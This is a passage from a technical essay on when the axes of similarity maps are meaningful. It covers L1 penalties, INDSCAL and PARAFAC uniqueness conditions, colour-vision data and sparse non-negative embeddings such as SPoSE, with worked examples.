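where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between items i and j. If we knew the order of the items along each axis, we could replace every absolute value with an ordinary difference, and the misfit would become a simple quadratic function without separate valleys. But there are many possible orders. Eight items have 40,320 orders on one axis and about 1.6 billion combinations on two, or about 200 million once we ignore mirror images and swapped axes. To change the order, two items have to pass each other, and the misfit may rise on the way. A program that only ever moves downhill gets stuck in a *local minimum*, a map that no small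 change improves even though a better map exists elsewhere.

Groenen and Heiser found many different local minima for city-block distances in any number of dimensions (*The Tunneling Method for Global Optimization in Multidimensional Scaling*). Euclidean scaling can also have many local minima. Borg and Mair (2017) simulated two-dimensional scaling based on the rank order of dissimilarities and found many local minima that fitted very well but differed substantially from each other (*The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*). Some did not recover the known arrangement behind the data very well, and standard programs show the user only one solution.

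Local minima are especially a problem for city-block scaling because two of them can have different axes, so a single run is weak evidence for an axis. A minimal check is to run the program from many starting positions and see whether the best-fitting maps match. Galiauskas also developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best map by ruling out whole groups of orders at a time.

### A penalty on the coordinates

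The second use of L1 keeps Euclidean distance and adds a cost:

Σᵢ<ⱼ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ Σₖ |xᵢₖ|

Here dᵢⱼ is the Euclidean distance between items i and j on the map, and λ is the penalty's weight. This objective is not a standard scaling method, so we have to work out its behaviour from the formula. Frank mentions a related idea from Andreas Buja and Deborah Swayne, who used the uniqueness of city-block axes to choose an orientation for Euclidean maps. L1 penalties are much more common elsewhere, including in non-negative embeddings of human judgements and in sparse autoencoders.

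Rotation leaves the first term unchanged, so the penalty alone determines the axes. For the four points, the absolute coordinates add up to 4 before rotation and about 5.66 (8 × 0.707) after it. The penalty therefore favours the original axes, as varimax does. This holds even if people's judgements follow city-block distance along the rotated axes, because the method compares the judgements only with Euclidean distances.

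The penalty also distorts the map by pulling every point towards the origin. If the square keeps its shape and λ is 1, the best map is seven-eighths of its original size. The effect of a given λ depends on the units of dissimilarity. If the dissimilarities and the map are both made ten times larger, the misfit grows a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect. A researcher who only wants to choose a rotation can avoid both problems by fitting the map without the penalty first, then rotating it to minimise the sum of absolute coordinates.

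The origin is a more serious problem, because Euclidean distances do not determine it either. If the origin is free to move, minimising the penalty puts it at the median of each column. If a researcher fixes it elsewhere, the axes can change completely. For example, if the four points are moved 10 units along the diagonal, so that their centre is at (7.07, 7.07), their absolute coordinates add up to 56.6 on the original axes but only 42.8 on axes turned by 45 degrees. Most of this reduction comes from pointing one axis at the distant cloud, whose position has nothing to do with how the items differ from one another.

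For some maps no orientation is clearly best. When many points are spread evenly around a circle, like the hues on a colour wheel, the sum of their absolute coordinates is nearly the same at every orientation. The lowest sum is 29% below the highest for four points, 8% below for eight and 0.05% below for a hundred. An optimiser would still return a definite pair of axes for the hundred points, but a tiny error in the judgements could turn the axes to a very different angle.

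A sparse solution therefore shows how the items are spread. If most items have only one strong property, the points form streaks along the axes, and an L1 penalty can identify them. But items can also be spread evenly, as the 16 rectangles would be if a Euclidean map placed them on a perfect grid at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along each axis. With the axes along width and height, the absolute coordinates add up to 64, the highest sum of any orientation. The lowest is 56.6, with the axes along the diagonals. An L1 penalty would therefore select the area-like and shape-like axes, purely because the experimenter used every combination of width and height. City-block scaling of additive judgements would recover width and height from the same rectangles.

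A sparsity criterion can therefore reject the axes that people used. Sparsity is evidence for an axis only if there is reason to expect most items to score near zero on it, measured from a meaningful origin. Non-negative coordinates can supply such an origin when zero means that a property is absent.

### Turning a map towards a list of features

Researchers can also look for sparsity in the relation between the map and a list of known features. The usual approach, property fitting, predicts each feature from the map's coordinates. Bibal, Marion and Frénay, in *Finding the Most Interpretable MDS Rotation for Sparse Linear Models*, instead predicted each coordinate from the features. Rotating the map doesn't change the total error of an ordinary regression, because the weights rotate with the map. Rotation does affect *lasso* regression, which adds an L1 penalty on the weights and so sets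 many of them to zero. At some angles, a few features are enough to predict each coordinate, while at others the regression needs many. The penalty applies to the regression weights rather than the coordinates, so the map keeps its size and shape.

Their method, *best interpretable rotation* (BIR), tries different angles for a two-dimensional map and picks the one with the best balance between prediction error and number of non-zero weights. Bibal and colleagues tested it on five medical datasets. They built each map from one set of measurements and explained it with another:

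| Dataset | Non-zero weights, average angle | Non-zero weights, BIR | Error, average angle | Error, BIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 9.1 | 6 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| Dermatology | 9.5 | 7 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Heart | 2.7 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 | 3 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Pima diabetes | 3.4 | 2 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

BIR found simpler descriptions in every case, and the error rose only for the Pima data. A random choice of angle would often do as well for the heart data, where 28% of angles give a model with two non-zero weights, but rarely for the Pima data, where fewer than 1% do.

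In *BIOT*, Bibal, Marion and colleagues (2021) extended the method to any number of dimensions. BIOT alternates between fitting lasso weights for the current orientation and finding the orientation that best matches the resulting predictions. In tests on three ecological datasets and one psychological dataset, it usually needed fewer features per axis than competing methods, with similar error on new items.

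The psychological data came from a study of stereotypes in the United States. Participants compared 80 social groups, such as students, athletes and celebrities, and rated them on 31 features. Before rotation, "wealthy" had a large weight on both the first and the third axis of a three-dimensional map. After rotation, the three axes corresponded mainly to wealth, to being traditional or conventional, and to not being smart. The original study had also identified the first two, but not smartness. The name of an axis can depend on how many dimensions the researcher keeps. With four dimensions, "traditional" and "conventional" moved onto separate axes, and a fifth added a political axis.

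The names also depend on the list of features. For rectangles, a list with log width and log height would favour one rotation, because each coordinate would need only one feature. A list with log area and log shape would favour axes at 45 degrees to these. The two lists contain the same information, and ordinary regression would predict the map equally well from either. The lasso gives different results for the two lists because it penalises the absolute size of each feature's coefficient.

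BIOT's axes are therefore interpretable partly by construction, like the sentiment coordinate of Rothe and colleagues. The lead investigator of the stereotype study found the results coherent with psychological theory. This is encouraging but weak support, because BIOT chooses axes that are easy to describe with the available features. A stricter test would shuffle the feature ratings among the social groups and run BIOT again. BIOT would still return a best orientation, but the real axes should predict new groups much better than axes fitted to the shuffled ratings.

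## INDSCAL and the axes that differences between people fix

Similarity studies usually collect judgements from many people, and researchers long averaged these before making a map, which treats differences between people as noise. In 1970 J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang of Bell Labs instead fitted one shared map to all the individual judgements, and showed that the differences between people can fix the axes of a Euclidean map. Their method, *INDSCAL* (individual differences scaling), relies on an assumption about how people differ and needs no sparsity criterion, city-block distance or list of features.

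### One map with personal weights

Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick had already tried to preserve individual differences in 1963 by looking for a few typical "points of view" among the participants and making a separate map for each. In a commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser quotes Carroll and Chang's objection that this was "little more powerful than doing separate scalings on the individual subjects". They thought it would be very surprising if the separate maps had nothing in common.

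In INDSCAL everyone shares one map, but each axis can matter more to some people than to others. The squared distance between items i and j for person p is

d²ₚᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₚₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

where xᵢₖ is the coordinate of item i on axis k of the shared map, and wₚₖ is the weight that person p gives to that axis. A weight of 4 doubles all differences along the axis, because distances grow with the square root of the weight. A weight of 0 means that the person ignores the axis.

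Double-centring the squared distances, as in classical scaling, turns them into scalar products. If the columns of the map X have mean zero, the table for person p becomes

Bₚ = X Wₚ Xᵀ

where Wₚ is a diagonal matrix, with the person's weights on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Those zeros are what will fix the axes.

C. B. Horan proposed this model first. Horan submitted the paper in 1964 but died in a road accident before finishing a doctorate, and Horan's supervisor, John Ross, saw it through to publication in 1969. Horan suggested averaging the scalar products over people and taking the eigenvectors of the result, which gives a map but not its orientation. Heiser (2016) recalls that when people asked Carroll how much credit Horan deserved, Carroll used to answer that Horan had neither estimated the weights nor solved the rotation problem.

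### Fitting the map by repeated regression

The formula for Bₚ contains the map twice, so finding the best map directly is a hard nonlinear problem. Carroll and Chang got round this by treating the two copies of X as if they were different tables. The more general model is

zₚᵢⱼ = Σₖ aₚₖ bᵢₖ cⱼₖ

They called it CANDECOMP, for canonical decomposition. If we hold any two of the three tables fixed, the model is linear in the third, and ordinary regression can estimate it. The algorithm works as follows:

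1. Convert each person's dissimilarities into scalar products.
2. Choose starting values for the two copies of the map, b and c.
3. Hold b and c fixed, and estimate each person's weights a by regressing that person's scalar products on the products bᵢₖcⱼₖ.
4. Hold a and c fixed and estimate b in the same way, then hold a and b fixed and estimate c.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the fit stops improving.

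At the end, b and c should agree apart from the scale of their columns, because the scalar product of items i and j doesn't depend on their order. They then serve as the shared map, and a holds the weights.

No step can make the fit worse, but the procedure can still fail to find the best solution. It also fits the scalar products rather than the judgements themselves. In *Nonmetric Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling*, Takane, Young and de Leeuw (1977) presented ALSCAL, an alternative that fits squared distances and can use judgements that are only rank orders. They considered the "unrotatable" dimensions one of the model's attractions.

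Separating the two copies usually works, but Unkel, Gower and Trendafilov (2013), in *On the Procrustean analogue of individual differences scaling (INDSCAL)*, list several ways it can fail. The two copies can end up different, some weights can come out negative, and sometimes no best solution exists, so the columns become more and more alike while the weights grow without limit. They suspect that in that last case the data do not suit the model, and would rather find out why than patch the algorithm.

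### Why the axes cannot turn

Suppose the four points A to D are animals, with size in the first column and ferocity in the second. A is large, C is small, B is fierce and D is tame. One person has weights (4, 1) and so judges mostly by size, and another has weights (1, 4) and judges mostly by ferocity. Their distances are:

| Pair | Weights (4, 1) | Weights (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A and C, which differ in size | 4 | 2 |
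| B and D, which differ in ferocity | 2 | 4 |
| Any two neighbours | 2.24 | 2.24 |

If we turn the axes by 45 degrees and give each person weights u and v on the new axes, the squared distance from A to C is 2u + 2v, and so is the squared distance from B to D. The turned axes can therefore only describe someone for whom the two distances are equal, which is true of neither person.

The matrices show the same thing. If we replace the map X by XQ, we must also replace Wₚ by QᵀWₚQ to keep the scalar products the same. For a 45-degree turn, both people's new matrices have 2.5 in each diagonal cell. The off-diagonal cells are −1.5 for the first person and 1.5 for the second. INDSCAL requires them to be zero, so the turned map does not fit.

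One person's judgements are not enough to fix the axes. The first person's judgements alone describe a diamond twice as long as it is wide. We could take that diamond as the shared map, give both axes a weight of 1, and rotate it to any angle without changing the fit. Averaging the two people's scalar products does not fix the axes either, because it removes the difference between the people, which is the evidence about the axes. Both axes then have a weight of 2.5, and every orientation fits.

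The same reasoning works for any number of people and axes, provided that no column of the map is a weighted sum of the others. de Leeuw and Pruzansky (1978), in *A New Computational Method to Fit the Weighted Euclidean Distance Model*, give a compact version, which amounts to this:

1. Choose the units of each axis so that its weights average 1 across people. The average of the tables Bₚ is then XXᵀ.
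2. Any other map that fits perfectly, in units chosen the same way, must have the same average. It is therefore XQ for some rotation Q.
3. The new map needs its own diagonal weight matrices Vₚ, with Wₚ = QVₚQᵀ, or equivalently WₚQ = QVₚ.
4. In row s and column t, this equation reads wₚₛqₛₜ = qₛₜvₚₜ. Wherever qₛₜ is not zero, the old weight wₚₛ must equal the new weight vₚₜ.
5. If column t of Q had non-zero entries in two rows, the two corresponding old axes would have equal weights for every person.

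So if at least one person weights the two axes in each pair differently, each column of Q has a single non-zero entry. Such a Q can only reorder the axes and reverse their signs. If everyone weights two axes equally, we can rotate them within their plane without loss of fit.

Suppose the two people had weights (4, 1) and (8, 2). Both would give size four times the weight of ferocity, so they would see the same diamond at different scales. After the change of units in step 1, each person's two weights would be equal, and the rescaled map could be rotated freely. Even if everyone gives more weight to size, the axes are therefore fixed only if people differ in the *relative* importance they give to size and ferocity.

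### From Cattell's parallel profiles to Kruskal's condition

The principle is older than INDSCAL and comes from factor analysis. Cattell (1944), in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, described seven ways to choose a rotation and considered parallel proportional profiles the most fundamental. Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, explain the reasoning. Suppose that two datasets share the same factors, but each factor's strength changes by a different proportion between them. Then only one orientation of the axes lets us turn the first dataset's loadings into the second's by multiplying each column by a constant, because any other orientation mixes factors that changed by different proportions.

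Richard Harshman developed the idea into PARAFAC (parallel factors) in 1970, the same year as Carroll and Chang's paper. PARAFAC is the same model as their CANDECOMP. The two were developed independently, with identical fitting algorithms. PARAFAC can analyse any three-way table, such as test scores arranged by test, person and occasion. Chemists use it to analyse spectra, where they take it for granted that true factors exist. Later researchers also used varied conditions to identify factors in neural networks.

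The mathematician Robert Jennrich gave the first proof that the axes are unique, but it required as many occasions as factors. In computer experiments, Harshman could recover at least six factors from only three occasions, which suggested that this requirement was too strict. Harshman (1972) then proved, in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, that two occasions can be enough for any number of factors. Every factor must change by a different percentage between the two occasions, and no column in either table of loadings may be a weighted sum of the others. In the animal example, the weight of size is 75% lower for the second person than for the first, and the weight of ferocity is 300% higher.

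Uniqueness can also fail for only some of the axes. If two factors change by the same percentage and a third by a different one, the first two can mix, but the third stays fixed. An INDSCAL solution with five axes may therefore contain three identified axes and a plane in which the other two are arbitrary.

Joseph Kruskal proved a more general condition in 1977. It uses the *k-rank* of a table, which is the largest number k for which no set of k columns contains a column that is a weighted sum of the others in the set. ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, state it as

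k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

where R is the number of factors, and A, B and C are the three tables. In INDSCAL two of the tables are copies of the map. With three axes that are not redundant, the map contributes 3 twice, so the weights need a k-rank of only 2. This means that no two axes may have proportional weights, which is the same condition as before. But if every item's third coordinate is a weighted sum of its first two, the map contributes at most 2 twice. The total can then be no more than 7, one short of the required 8.

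Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness but is not always necessary for it. Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos proved that in the general three-way model it is necessary for two or three factors but not for four. Their four-factor example has a unique solution even though its k-ranks add up to 8 instead of the required 10. Moving a single zero to another row made the solution non-unique without changing any of the ranks, so ranks alone cannot always determine whether a solution is unique.

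### What kind of axis this is

Harshman and Lundy point out that uniqueness alone is easy to obtain, since principal components are also unique, but only by convention. They want the condition that fixes the axes to be plausible for the data, to fail for some datasets, and to have only one sensible explanation when it holds. They argue that PARAFAC can meet all three requirements. If distances repeatedly stretch and shrink along the same directions, the pattern is hard to explain without a common influence acting along each direction.

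INDSCAL can work even when the items don't form clusters or streaks. An L1 penalty selects the diagonals of the grid of 16 rectangles, but INDSCAL recovers width and height if some people care more about width and others more about height.

However, INDSCAL finds the axes that people weight differently, which may not be the ones they use when judging. If everyone weights width and height in the same proportion, the data don't determine the axes, even if width and height are what people compare. And if people differ mainly in how much weight they give to area and shape, the axes will be area and shape.

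### Colour maps of people with red–green deficiencies

Carl Helm's 1959 colour experiment is a good test because there is independent evidence of how the participants differed. According to R Documentation's *Helm's color data*, ten of the 14 participants had normal colour vision and four had red–green deficiencies of varying severity, which a standard discrimination test had identified. Participants arranged tiles of ten different hues, three at a time, so that the distances between the tiles matched how different the colours looked. Two people did the task twice, which makes 16 sets of judgements.

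Carroll and Chang analysed these data with INDSCAL, and so did others. The most informative published figures are in Lingoes and Borg (1978), in *A Direct Approach to Individual Differences Scaling Using Increasingly Complex Transformations*. Their program, PINDIS, fits the same kind of personal weights but also measures how well the shared map fits *without* them. Lingoes and Borg built a two-dimensional map from the people with normal vision alone. It showed the usual colour circle, with red–green as the vertical axis. They then held this map fixed and asked how well it described the people with colour deficiencies. The fit is a squared correlation, so 1 is perfect:

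| Set of judgements | Shared map, no weights | Shared map, personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vision, average of 11 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Deficient, set 1 | 0.891 | 0.920 |
| Deficient, set 2 | 0.911 | 0.949 |
| Deficient, set 3 | 0.437 | 0.823 |
| Deficient, set 4 | 0.943 | 0.968 |
| Deficient, set 5 | 0.496 | 0.754 |

People with normal vision gave the two axes nearly equal weight. All five sets from people with deficiencies had less weight on the red–green axis, which squeezed the circle into an ellipse. In the two most severe cases, the ellipse was almost a line, running from green and yellow at one end to purple at the other.

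Lingoes and Borg also tried a more flexible description, in which each colour could move towards or away from the centre by a different amount for each person. This takes ten numbers per person instead of two, yet it raised the average fit for the deficient group only from 0.883 to 0.887. Stretching two shared axes therefore fits this group almost as well, as one would expect if INDSCAL's assumption holds for them.

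These results support the interpretation of the axis better than a name chosen by looking at the map would, because the red–green weight separates people whom a different test had already separated. The compression also appears with illusory colours. In *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers*, participants compared the colours that flickering patterns such as Benham's disk produce. The maps of six people with normal vision resembled the hue circle, and those of five people with red–green deficiencies were compressed along the red–green axis.

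The figures are weaker evidence that the method can *discover* the axis, because Lingoes and Borg took the orientation from the normal group and tested the others against it. People with normal vision have nearly the same weights as one another, and the weights improve their fit by only 0.003. Sparsity criteria would hardly help to fix the orientation either, because the hues are spread around a circle. If INDSCAL finds a red–green axis in the pooled data, this is mostly because of a few people with unusual colour vision, and a sample without them could give a quite different orientation. However, *In Memoriam J. Douglas Carroll 1939–2011* credits a 1980 paper by Chang and Carroll with showing that INDSCAL could detect colour-blindness.

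The shared map may also leave out a dimension that only some people have. Helm found that the maps of people with color deficiencies needed more than two dimensions, and attributed the extra ones to a tendency to underestimate large differences. There may be a different reason in deuteranomaly, a common deficiency. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, studied men with this deficiency, whose vision probably relies on two slightly different long-wave receptors. INDSCAL can represent a dimension that only some people have by giving everyone else a weight of zero on it, but not if the researcher builds the shared map only from people with normal vision or keeps too few dimensions.

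### People may turn the map as well as stretch it

INDSCAL does not allow one person to judge animals by size and ferocity while another judges them by some mixture of the two. Carroll and Chang's 1972 model, *IDIOSCAL*, relaxes this by letting each person rotate the shared map before stretching it. The diagonal matrix Wₚ becomes a symmetric matrix Cₚ, whose off-diagonal entries can be non-zero. If we rotate the shared map by Q, we can replace every Cₚ by QᵀCₚQ, which the model also allows and which leaves the distances unchanged. The shared axes are therefore arbitrary again, because INDSCAL could identify them only by requiring the off-diagonal entries of Wₚ to be zero.

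Whether those zeros are justified is an empirical question that data from two people can never answer. If two people's maps have the same number of dimensions, some shared map always accounts for both by stretching along its axes alone. The two people's judgments therefore fix a set of axes, but any other judgments would also have fixed some set of axes.

A third person's judgements can contradict the model. Suppose someone judges the four animals mainly by size and ferocity added together, and sees A and B as 1.41 apart but A and D as 2.83 apart. No choice of weights on the size and ferocity axes that the other two people fixed can fit these distances, because every choice puts all neighbours equally far apart. De Leeuw and Pruzansky derived the general rule that perfect data must satisfy to fit the model. If we rescale the shared map so that the matrices Cₚ add up to the identity matrix,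 multiplying any two of them must give the same result in either order.

Researchers can test shared axes by comparing the fit with and without personal rotations. For the people with normal colour vision, giving each person their own axes raised the average fit from 0.982 to 0.983. In a study of political parties, which Lingoes and Borg also reanalysed, it rose from 0.778 to 0.786, so shared axes were good enough in both cases. This is weaker evidence for shared axes than the small gains suggest, because the weights themselves added very little for these people, and a person whose weights barely stretch the map can't show a clear preference for one set of axes.

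A more awkward problem arises if everyone shares the same axes but the axes are not at right angles. Someone who sees large animals as fiercer might treat a difference in size as partly a difference in ferocity. Harshman showed, in work on a more general model called PARAFAC2, that INDSCAL cannot represent this. When he used artificial data built on such oblique axes, INDSCAL returned the wrong axes and a distorted map, yet predicted the data almost as well as the correct solution did. INDSCAL can therefore fit the data well and give a unique solution whose axes are wrong. PARAFAC2 also estimates the angles between the axes, so researchers can use it to check whether right angles are a reasonable assumption.

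### When weights add almost nothing

Lingoes and Borg's most serious criticism was that INDSCAL users do not check how much the weights improve the fit. People's weights can be widely scattered on a plot even if an unweighted map would describe everyone nearly as well. In the study of political parties, 14 people in West Germany chose which of two statements better described how close they felt to various parties. The average map had a mean fit of 0.773 without weights and 0.778 with them. Giving each point on the map its own weight raised the fit to 0.926, but this used 12 numbers per person instead of two.

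Stretching the axes cannot capture every difference between people. Most of the group were left-leaning psychology students, who arranged the parties roughly from nationalist to communist. The exception was a conservative of about forty, whose map folded this line at his favourite party, so that parties on either side of it ended up close together. Stretching cannot produce such a fold, so weighting the axes improved the average map's fit to his judgements only from 0.155 to 0.167. His judgements were stable over eight weeks of testing, so random error does not explain the mismatch.

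Lingoes and Borg report that over a wide range of data, weights on the axes generally did little better than no weights. They had no statistical theory for judging how large a gain should count, and models with more free parameters will always fit better. But the finding matters for the axes because the gain from weights is also the evidence for their orientation. When they rotated the shared map away from its best orientation in some tests, the fit usually dropped very little.

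In the animal example, with weights of (4, 1) and (1, 4), turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves 26% of the sum of squared scalar products unexplained, even with the best weights for the new axes. With weights of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), it leaves only 1%. The axes are mathematically identified in both cases, but errors in real judgements could easily hide a 1% difference. So one should check both whether the weights are proportional and how much worse the fit gets when the axes turn. The colour data pass this check only because they include people with colour-vision deficiencies.

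### Reading the weights and testing the axes

The size of a weight depends on the units of the axis. If we double every animal's size coordinate and divide everyone's size weight by four, all the distances stay the same. The weights (4, 1) and (1, 4) become (1, 1) and (0.25, 4), and the first person, who seemed to care mostly about size, now seems to care about both dimensions equally. The comparison between people doesn't change, because the first person's size weight is four times the second person's in both versions.

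INDSCAL settles the units by giving every column of the map the same length. When Lingoes and Borg pooled all 16 sets of colour judgements in PINDIS, the shared map flattened along the red–green axis because some participants hardly used it. INDSCAL's shared map would not have flattened in the same way, and the difference would have appeared only in the weights. Researchers also often rescale each person's data to a common size, which multiplies all of that person's weights by the same factor. After that, it is safest to compare ratios between people, such as the ratio of each person's red–green weight to their other weight.

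Choosing units in this way does not affect the axes. Some versions of the method also require the columns of the map to be uncorrelated across the items, partly because this prevents the runaway solutions mentioned earlier. Unkel and colleagues object that this requirement changes the model, not just its units. If the larger animals in a study tend to be fiercer, such a method cannot return both size and ferocity as axes, just as factor analysis with uncorrelated factors cannot return correlated abilities.

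Sampling error is a separate problem. To test for it, Harshman and Lundy recommend splitting the data at random into two halves, fitting the model to each, and checking whether the same axes appear in both. If they don't, the axes should not be interpreted. With INDSCAL it is natural to split the data by person, because differences between people provide the evidence for the axes' orientation. The test can be hard to pass when that evidence comes from a minority. Helm's sample had only four colour-deficient participants, so a random split might put three of them in one half and one in the other.

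A wrong model can pass the test. If the true axes are oblique, both halves will probably give similar wrong axes, because the error comes from the model, not the sample. The theorems prove that the axes are unique *if* people share them and differ only in how much they stretch them. Researchers have to check this assumption separately for colours, animals or political parties, by comparing INDSCAL with less restrictive models and by finding measurements outside the similarity judgements that predict the weights, as the colour-vision test did.

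## Sparse embeddings of human similarity judgements

INDSCAL needs a table of dissimilarities from each person. That is practical for ten colours, but a set of 1,854 everyday objects allows 1.06 billion comparisons of three objects. Psychologists who study sets of this size collect a small sample of the comparisons from thousands of people and pool the answers. Pooling discards the differences between people that INDSCAL uses to fix its axes. The newer methods fix the axes by requiring every coordinate to be zero or positive and adding a penalty that pushes most coordinates to zero. Both ideas come from work on images in the 1990s.

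### Sparse coding and non-negative factorisation

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced *sparse coding* in 1996 as an account of cells early in the visual system. It describes a patch of a photograph, x, as a sum of learned patterns. The patterns are the columns of a table Φ, and the list a holds the amount of each. The method looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

|x − Φa|² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

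over many patches, while keeping the length of each pattern fixed. The absolute value is one of several costs that Olshausen and Field tried. From natural scenes they obtained small oriented edges, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the visual cortex.

As in L1-penalised scaling, rotation leaves the first term unchanged, so the penalty must determine the axes. These axes are meaningful only if most items really score near zero on most of them.

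Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularised *non-negative matrix factorisation* in 1999. It approximates a data table V by a product WH, usually by minimising the squared error, with no negative numbers in W or H. Principal components of face images cover the whole face and partly cancel one another. Lee and Seung's method only adds patterns together, and many of the patterns it found in face images looked like parts of a face, such as eyes or a mouth.

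Requiring coordinates to be nonnegative restricts rotation. If a table of similarities S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has one row per item, then WQ fits equally well for any rotation Q, but it may contain negative entries. If the only items are (2, 1) and (1, 2), we can rotate the axes by up to 26 degrees either way before any coordinate becomes negative. If we add the items (1, 0) and (0, 1), even the smallest rotation makes a coordinate negative.

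The same holds in any number of dimensions if each axis has a "pure" item, which scores zero on all the other axes. The rotation Q turns the pure item for axis k into a multiple of row k of Q, so every entry of Q must be zero or positive. The rows of Q are also perpendicular, so no two of them can be non-zero in the same column. Q can therefore only reorder the axes.

Simulation results support this reasoning. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) fitted WWᵀ to artificial similarities with known dimensions. Their method, SRF, recovered the dimensions accurately when each item belonged to few of them, and less accurately as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping.

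### Finding the intruder

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell combined the two constraints, sparsity and non-negativity, to learn word vectors from text. They tested the columns with *word intrusion*, a task that other researchers had devised for topic models. A participant sees five words that score high on one column and an intruder that scores low on it but high on another, and tries to pick out the intruder. In the set "apple", "pear", "plum", "cherry", "peach" and "lawyer", the intruder is "lawyer". If the column has no theme, participants have to guess and are right one time in six. Participants found the intruder far more often for the sparse, non-negative columns than for those of singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that orders its axes by variance.

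Because the task has a correct answer, people can't pass it by inventing a plausible theme. But it tests only the highest-scoring items in a column, and axes ordered by variance are only one possible comparison. Random mixtures of the same columns would be a better control, since Bolukbasi's annotators saw patterns in random mixtures of BERT's columns as often as in the columns themselves.

### SPoSE and the odd-one-out task

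*Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied both constraints to similarity judgements. Online workers saw unlabelled photographs of three objects and picked the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but it might go with a lipstick if the third object is a rock, because both are red. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,450,119 usable judgements, about 0.14% of all possible triplets.

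Their model, *SPoSE* (sparse positive similarity embedding), gives each object a list of non-negative coordinates. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists,

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ xᵢₖxⱼₖ

and the probability that people keep i and j together and reject the third object, m, is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₘ) + exp(Sⱼₘ)]

Here are invented coordinates for three objects:

| Object | Food | Red | Comes in a container |
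|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, all of it from the food column. The full calculation gives:

| Pair kept together | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 2.1 | 8.17 | Lipstick | 62% |
| Tomato and lipstick | 1.2 | 3.32 | Milk | 25% |
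| Milk and lipstick | 0.5 | 1.65 | Tomato | 13% |

Rotating the food and red axes by 45 degrees would leave every number in the second table unchanged, but milk would score −0.99 on one of the new axes. Milk scores zero on the red axis and lipstick scores zero on the food axis, so even a slight rotation would make one of their coordinates negative.

The program looks for the coordinates that minimise

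−Σ log Pr(chosen pair) + λ Σᵢ Σₖ xᵢₖ

where the first sum runs over the judgements. Zheng and colleagues fitted the model to 90% of the data and chose λ by how well the model predicted the other 10%. They started with 90 columns, many of which shrank almost to zero, and kept the 49 with an average value of at least 0.02. A typical object has 14 non-zero coordinates, and the range is from 3 to 29.

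Columns disappear because merging similar ones lowers the L1 penalty. Two nearly identical columns u and v add uuᵀ + vvᵀ to the similarities. The single column (u + v)/√2 adds almost the same amount, but its penalty is 29% lower. Merging helps in choosing the number of columns, but as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, it can also fuse two real properties that nearly always occur together. The penalty would also remove a property that all 1,854 objects share equally, because such a property would raise all three similarities in every triplet by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged.

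### Evidence for the 49 dimensions

SPoSE predicts people's choices well. It got 63.7% of new triplets right, compared with 33% for guessing. Even the best possible model would get only 67.3%, because people disagree with one another. For 48 objects that were never compared with each other in the training data, its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. Giving each object the category of its nearest neighbor in the embedding put 84.6% of objects in the right one of 23 categories.

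None of these scores is evidence that the individual columns carry meaning, because they depend only on dot products and angles, and a random rotation of the 49 columns would give the same scores. Good prediction doesn't even guarantee that the space is right. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used linear transformations to fit 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements, simulated answers from each model in turn, and checked which model predicted those answers best. Even with millions of simulated trials, the model that had produced the answers was the best predictor less than 80% of the time.

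Conversely, columns that make sense to people may predict their judgements badly. Zheng and colleagues also tested Murphy's word vectors, whose columns had done well on word intrusion. The 50-column version predicted 39.7% of the triplets correctly and the 2,500-column version 49.1%, although the available vocabulary limited this comparison to 129 triplets.

In one of two analyses of the columns themselves, Zheng and colleagues fitted the model 12 times from different random starting points and got between 47 and 50 columns. On average, 38.75 columns matched between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8, so about four-fifths of the columns are stable by this standard. All the runs used the same judgements, so the comparison checks for local minima but not for sampling error.

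The other analysis used regression to predict the SPoSE columns from 5,929 properties that people had named when describing objects, such as "made of metal" or "is red". For objects left out of the fit, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.58. The most useful properties for one column were about being an animal, and those for other columns were about being metal, wooden or red. The regression allowed only positive weights and penalised large ones, so it should do worse on rotated columns. Repeating it on rotated columns would show how much of the 0.58 is specific to SPoSE's axes.

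Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, then asked people to label the 49 dimensions. Participants found most of them easy to label and largely agreed on the labels, such as "food-related" or "red". Maximilian Riesenhuber reviewed the results in a commentary, *How the mind sees the world* (2020).

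Naming is a lenient test because people who see a row of top-scoring pictures will look for something the pictures share, and the task doesn't require them to notice a picture that doesn't fit. Agreement between participants shows that a label isn't purely one person's invention, but participants could also agree on a label for a mixture of two dimensions if one dimension dominates the top pictures.

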